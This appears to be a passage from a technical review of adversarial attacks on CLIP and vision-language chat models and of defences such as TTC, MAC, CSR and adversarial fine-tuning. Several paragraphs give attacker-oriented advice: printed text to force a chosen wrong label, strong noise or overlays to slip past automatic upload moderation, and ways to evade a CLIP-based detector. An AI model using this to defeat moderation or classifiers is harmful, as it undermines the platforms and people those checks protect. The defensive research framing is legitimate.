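Changing every pixel value by one level (1/255) gives a PSNR of at least 48 decibels, and people are very unlikely to notice the change. A perturbation budget of 8/255 guarantees at least 30 decibels. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 produces plainly visible grain and gives a PSNR of about 20 decibels before clipping.

Visible corruptions such as heavy grain or a grid of hexagons may arouse suspicion if moderators review uploads. But the attacker loses little by using them when the only check is automatic and viewers just have to recognise the object.

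### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker with access to gradients can target a particular wrong class by lowering the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Nie and colleagues' targeted PGD attack at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.0%, though accuracy doesn't measure how often the model chose the attacker's class.

Noise offers no such choice to an attacker without queries.

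Written words are an exception among simple changes. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight fixed places on each ImageNet photo. This takes no gradients or queries, only a guess at a class name. The table shows how often each model chose the printed class:

| Model | CLIP | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.4% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-101 | 37.8% | 0.03% |
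| ViT-B/32 | 13.1% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 25.1% | 0.02% |

CLIP responds to writing as well as to objects because it learned from captioned web images, many of which contain words that also appear in their captions. The supervised models also made mistakes, but they almost never chose the class printed on the photo. On the small CIFAR-10 images, with four printed words and only ten classes, the CLIP ResNet-50 chose the printed class 99.4% of the time.

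### Transfer between models

The perturbations from the supervised ResNet-152 hardly affected CLIP's ViT-B/32. Its accuracy was between 61.0% and 62.8% under four transfer attacks, compared with 63.4% on clean images, and with 1,000 test images a difference of two points could be due to chance. But the same perturbations reduced the accuracy of a supervised ResNet-50, which is closely related to the substitute, from 76.1% to between 47.9% and 56.2%.

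Perturbations transfer much better between systems that share an encoder. In *Break the Visual Perception*, a perturbation computed on OpenAI's CLIP encoder also misled four chat models built on it. Their caption scores fell from about 31 or 32 to between 16.8 and 20.3. The attacker had white-box access to the part of each model that the attack targeted.

Attacking with noise doesn't require a model similar to the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all ten CLIP and supervised models lost between 36% and 67% of their clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severity levels. An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs would do better with strong noise than with a faint perturbation computed on the wrong kind of model.

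### Resizing and JPEG compression

Shrinking an image and compressing it as a JPEG both remove fine detail, where most of a PGD perturbation lies. Nie and colleagues measured how strongly CLIP's loss responds to each spatial frequency, from broad gradients of light to pixel-level texture, and found that the response extended well into the middle and high frequencies. When they confined an attack to low frequencies, it needed a perturbation of about 16/255 to do the damage that a high-frequency attack did at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the image.

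Their tests of a low-pass filter, which blurs away fine detail, are a reasonable guide to what resizing would do. The filter was applied to PGD images at 1/255:

| Model and datasets | Clean: unfiltered; filtered | Attacked: unfiltered; filtered |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, general objects | 76.7%; 74.8% | 4.0%; 38.0% |
| ViT-B/32, fine-grained | 71.8%; 62.0% | 0.3%; 18.9% |
| ViT-L/14, general objects | 83.7%; 84.0% | 4.0%; 66.9% |
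| ViT-L/14, fine-grained | 84.2%; 78.8% | 0.3%; 51.7% |

Blurring undid much of the attack, especially for the larger model. Attacks with a larger perturbation budget withstand blurring better. At 4/255, a ViT-B/16 had 37.4% accuracy on general objects and 11.3% on fine-grained classes after blurring.

Xing and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of each image. Average accuracy was 33.3% under PGD at 1/255 and 7.8% at 4/255. An attacker who knows how a service resizes images can include the resizing when computing the gradient, but these tests don't cover that case.

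Fine noise also loses strength when an image shrinks, but the attacker can start with much more of it. Overlays with large shapes are the safest choice when the attacker doesn't know how the service will process the image.

### False stability

Random noise can be used as an attack, but it can also disrupt a gradient attack. Xing and colleagues found that weak noise shifted the embeddings of PGD images less than those of clean images, but stronger noise did not. They call this resistance to weak noise "false stability" because small random changes barely disturb the wrong answer.

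Random noise has less effect on an image after PGD than on a clean image. Their explanation is that PGD has already moved the image along the directions the encoder responds to most, and noise has only a tiny component in those directions. But noise added to a clean image also has only a tiny component in those directions, so this doesn't explain the difference. Another possibility is that PGD increases the loss until it levels off, leaving the image in a region where small changes have little effect.

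Weak random noise is a poor defence against PGD. Adding noise of up to 4/255 to images that PGD had altered by 1/255 raised average accuracy only from 2.70% to 3.86%. When the attack also used 4/255, accuracy was 0.09% without noise and 0.06% with it.

Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found in *On the Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* that adding Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy under attack. The two findings are compatible if their noise was stronger. Their full method uses the noisy image to guide the attacked image's embedding towards that of a cleaner image, and they report an average gain of 9.77 points on 16 datasets.

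Defensive noise strong enough to disrupt a gradient-based perturbation can also make CLIP misclassify clean images. It makes a noise attack slightly stronger, because it adds to the attacker's noise. If an upload has noise of σ = 0.12 and the defender adds noise of σ = 0.05, the total is σ = 0.13.

Combining a corruption with a gradient attack doesn't necessarily help the attacker, as Jabary and colleagues found when they added FGSM to their masks.

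### Defences against informed attackers

Xing and colleagues turned false stability into a defence called test-time counterattack, or TTC. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
2. If it moves by at least 20%, treat the image as unattacked and classify the noisy version.
3. Otherwise, use gradient steps to push the embedding away from its current position, on the assumption that this position is wrong.

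With two steps, TTC raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while average clean accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. Clean accuracy fell much more on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. Against attacks at 4/255, TTC with five steps averaged 20.6% accuracy and lowered clean ImageNet accuracy to 34.0%.

In these tests, the attacker knows the model but not the defence. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows the defence could include the counterattack in the PGD objective, but they give no results for that attack.

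In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) found that TTC largely failed even against an uninformed attacker who used 100 PGD steps at 4/255. Their replacement, MAC, makes a second version of the image by slightly rotating, shifting or rescaling it, and sometimes adding blur, colour changes or weak noise. It then measures how much such alterations move the embedding of each version, and counterattacks more strongly when the embedding moves further.

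Kim and Um also designed an attack against MAC itself. The attacker differentiates through the whole defence, using approximations where necessary. The table gives average accuracy on ten datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks, and R-TPT is a slower defence that adjusts the text prompt for each image:

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Attack designed for MAC |
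|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 56.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| R-TPT | 59.3% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 36.2% |

MAC lost about 70% of its clean accuracy once the attacker knew how it worked. It is still better than no defence, but a security engineer should use the 17.5% figure. R-TPT's 36.2% doesn't show that it is safer than MAC, because the attack in that column targeted MAC, and an attack designed for R-TPT could do much more damage.

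MAC detects attacks that TTC's noise test misses because PGD images are stable under weak random noise but fragile under blur and small geometric changes. Nie and colleagues observed the same fragility in 1,000 ImageNet images. Removing fine detail quickly changed the embeddings of attacked images, while those of clean images and images with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 remained stable.

The CSR defence blurs the image and compares the blurred version's embedding with the original's. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, CSR takes three gradient steps that pull the embedding towards the blurred version and away from the original. On a CLIP ViT-B/16, CSR raised average accuracy under PGD at 1/255 to 58.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%.

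On some datasets, CSR was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy on aircraft was 31.2% under attack and 22.7% without, and on photos labelled by country it was 22.9% and 16.6%. This is probably because PGD uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. Reversing it can then correct images that CLIP would have misclassified even without the attack. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to keep this information out of the perturbation, so CSR's security, like MAC's, is best measured by its accuracy against such an attacker.

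### Does a PGD perturbation look like noise to CLIP?

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on four other classifiers. It compares each image's embedding with those of ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set the weights.

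They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images:

| Classifier attacked | PGD | Square (queries) | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.7% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
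| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

PGD at 8/255 moved the images towards phrases about noise and damage. Krakover and colleagues attribute the weaker results for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool to the shape of their perturbations, which follow the edges in the picture and look less like random noise. The size of the perturbations could also explain these results, because Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool look for the smallest change that works, while PGD and Square had a fixed budget. Testing all four attacks at the same perturbation size would separate the two explanations.

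Despite this result, CLIP may still be unreliable at naming noise. The phrase "An image with noise" worked well for detection, but "A noisy image" was useless. Adachi and colleagues' model was also poor at recognising noise. The detector avoids this problem by measuring how unusual an image's similarities are compared with those of clean images.

An operator could use the same method to look for corrupted uploads, but the method might also flag harmless photos with sensor noise. Since the detector uses a public CLIP model, an attacker with gradient access could lower the detector's score while fooling the classifier.

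### Adversarial fine-tuning

Retraining the image encoder on attacked images is a more lasting defence. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the sentence for its correct class. FARE needs no labels, because it trains the encoder to keep each attacked image's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 with both methods on Tiny ImageNet and then attacked the resulting models directly. The budget in the first column is the one used in training:

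| Model | Average clean accuracy, 16 datasets | Average under PGD, 4/255 | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5% | 0.1% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA, 1/255 | 40.3% | 6.5% | 34.9% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 35.6% | 10.0% | 27.8% |
| FARE, 1/255 | 51.0% | 1.5% | 48.8% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 46.2% | 3.7% | 40.5% |

Under the weaker attack at 1/255, the TeCoA model trained at 1/255 scored 26.5% and the FARE model trained at the same strength scored 20.0%. FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean accuracy but gives less protection.

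Nie and colleagues report much better results for versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, TeCoA's accuracy on general objects fell only from 66.3% to 65.0%, and FARE's from 66.6% to 65.4%. Such small drops would be surprising if the attack targeted the fine-tuned models. It may have targeted the original CLIP instead, in which case the test measures transfer to the fine-tuned models. The choice of training data may also have contributed.

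Fine-tuning makes the encoder less sensitive to weak random noise. Xing and colleagues found that it reduced the movement of clean images' embeddings by orders of magnitude. But weak noise causes few errors even without fine-tuning, and the evidence from other models on stronger corruptions is mixed. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained handwriting classifier did worse than an ordinary one under strong noise, while Co and colleagues' adversarially trained network was partly protected against Perlin patterns.

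The loss of clean accuracy also limits how much fine-tuning can help. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which used 80 prompt templates, the original CLIP ViT-B/32 averaged 37.2% on ImageNet across five severity levels of Gaussian noise. Adjusted for the lower clean accuracy that Xing and colleagues measured, that average would be about 35%. TeCoA trained at 1/255 scores 34.9% without noise, so even if noise never changed its predictions, it would only match the original CLIP's adjusted average under noise.

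TeCoA could still do better at the highest severity, where ordinary CLIP models lose most of their accuracy, and FARE has more room for improvement. Its success rate against noise might also look good only because fewer correct answers are left to change.

Training on ImageNet reduces the loss of clean accuracy there, but not on other tasks. Nie and colleagues' TeCoA version of ViT-B/16 scored 56.3% on clean ImageNet photos, compared with 63.9% for the original. On clean photos of flowers, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 21.3%.
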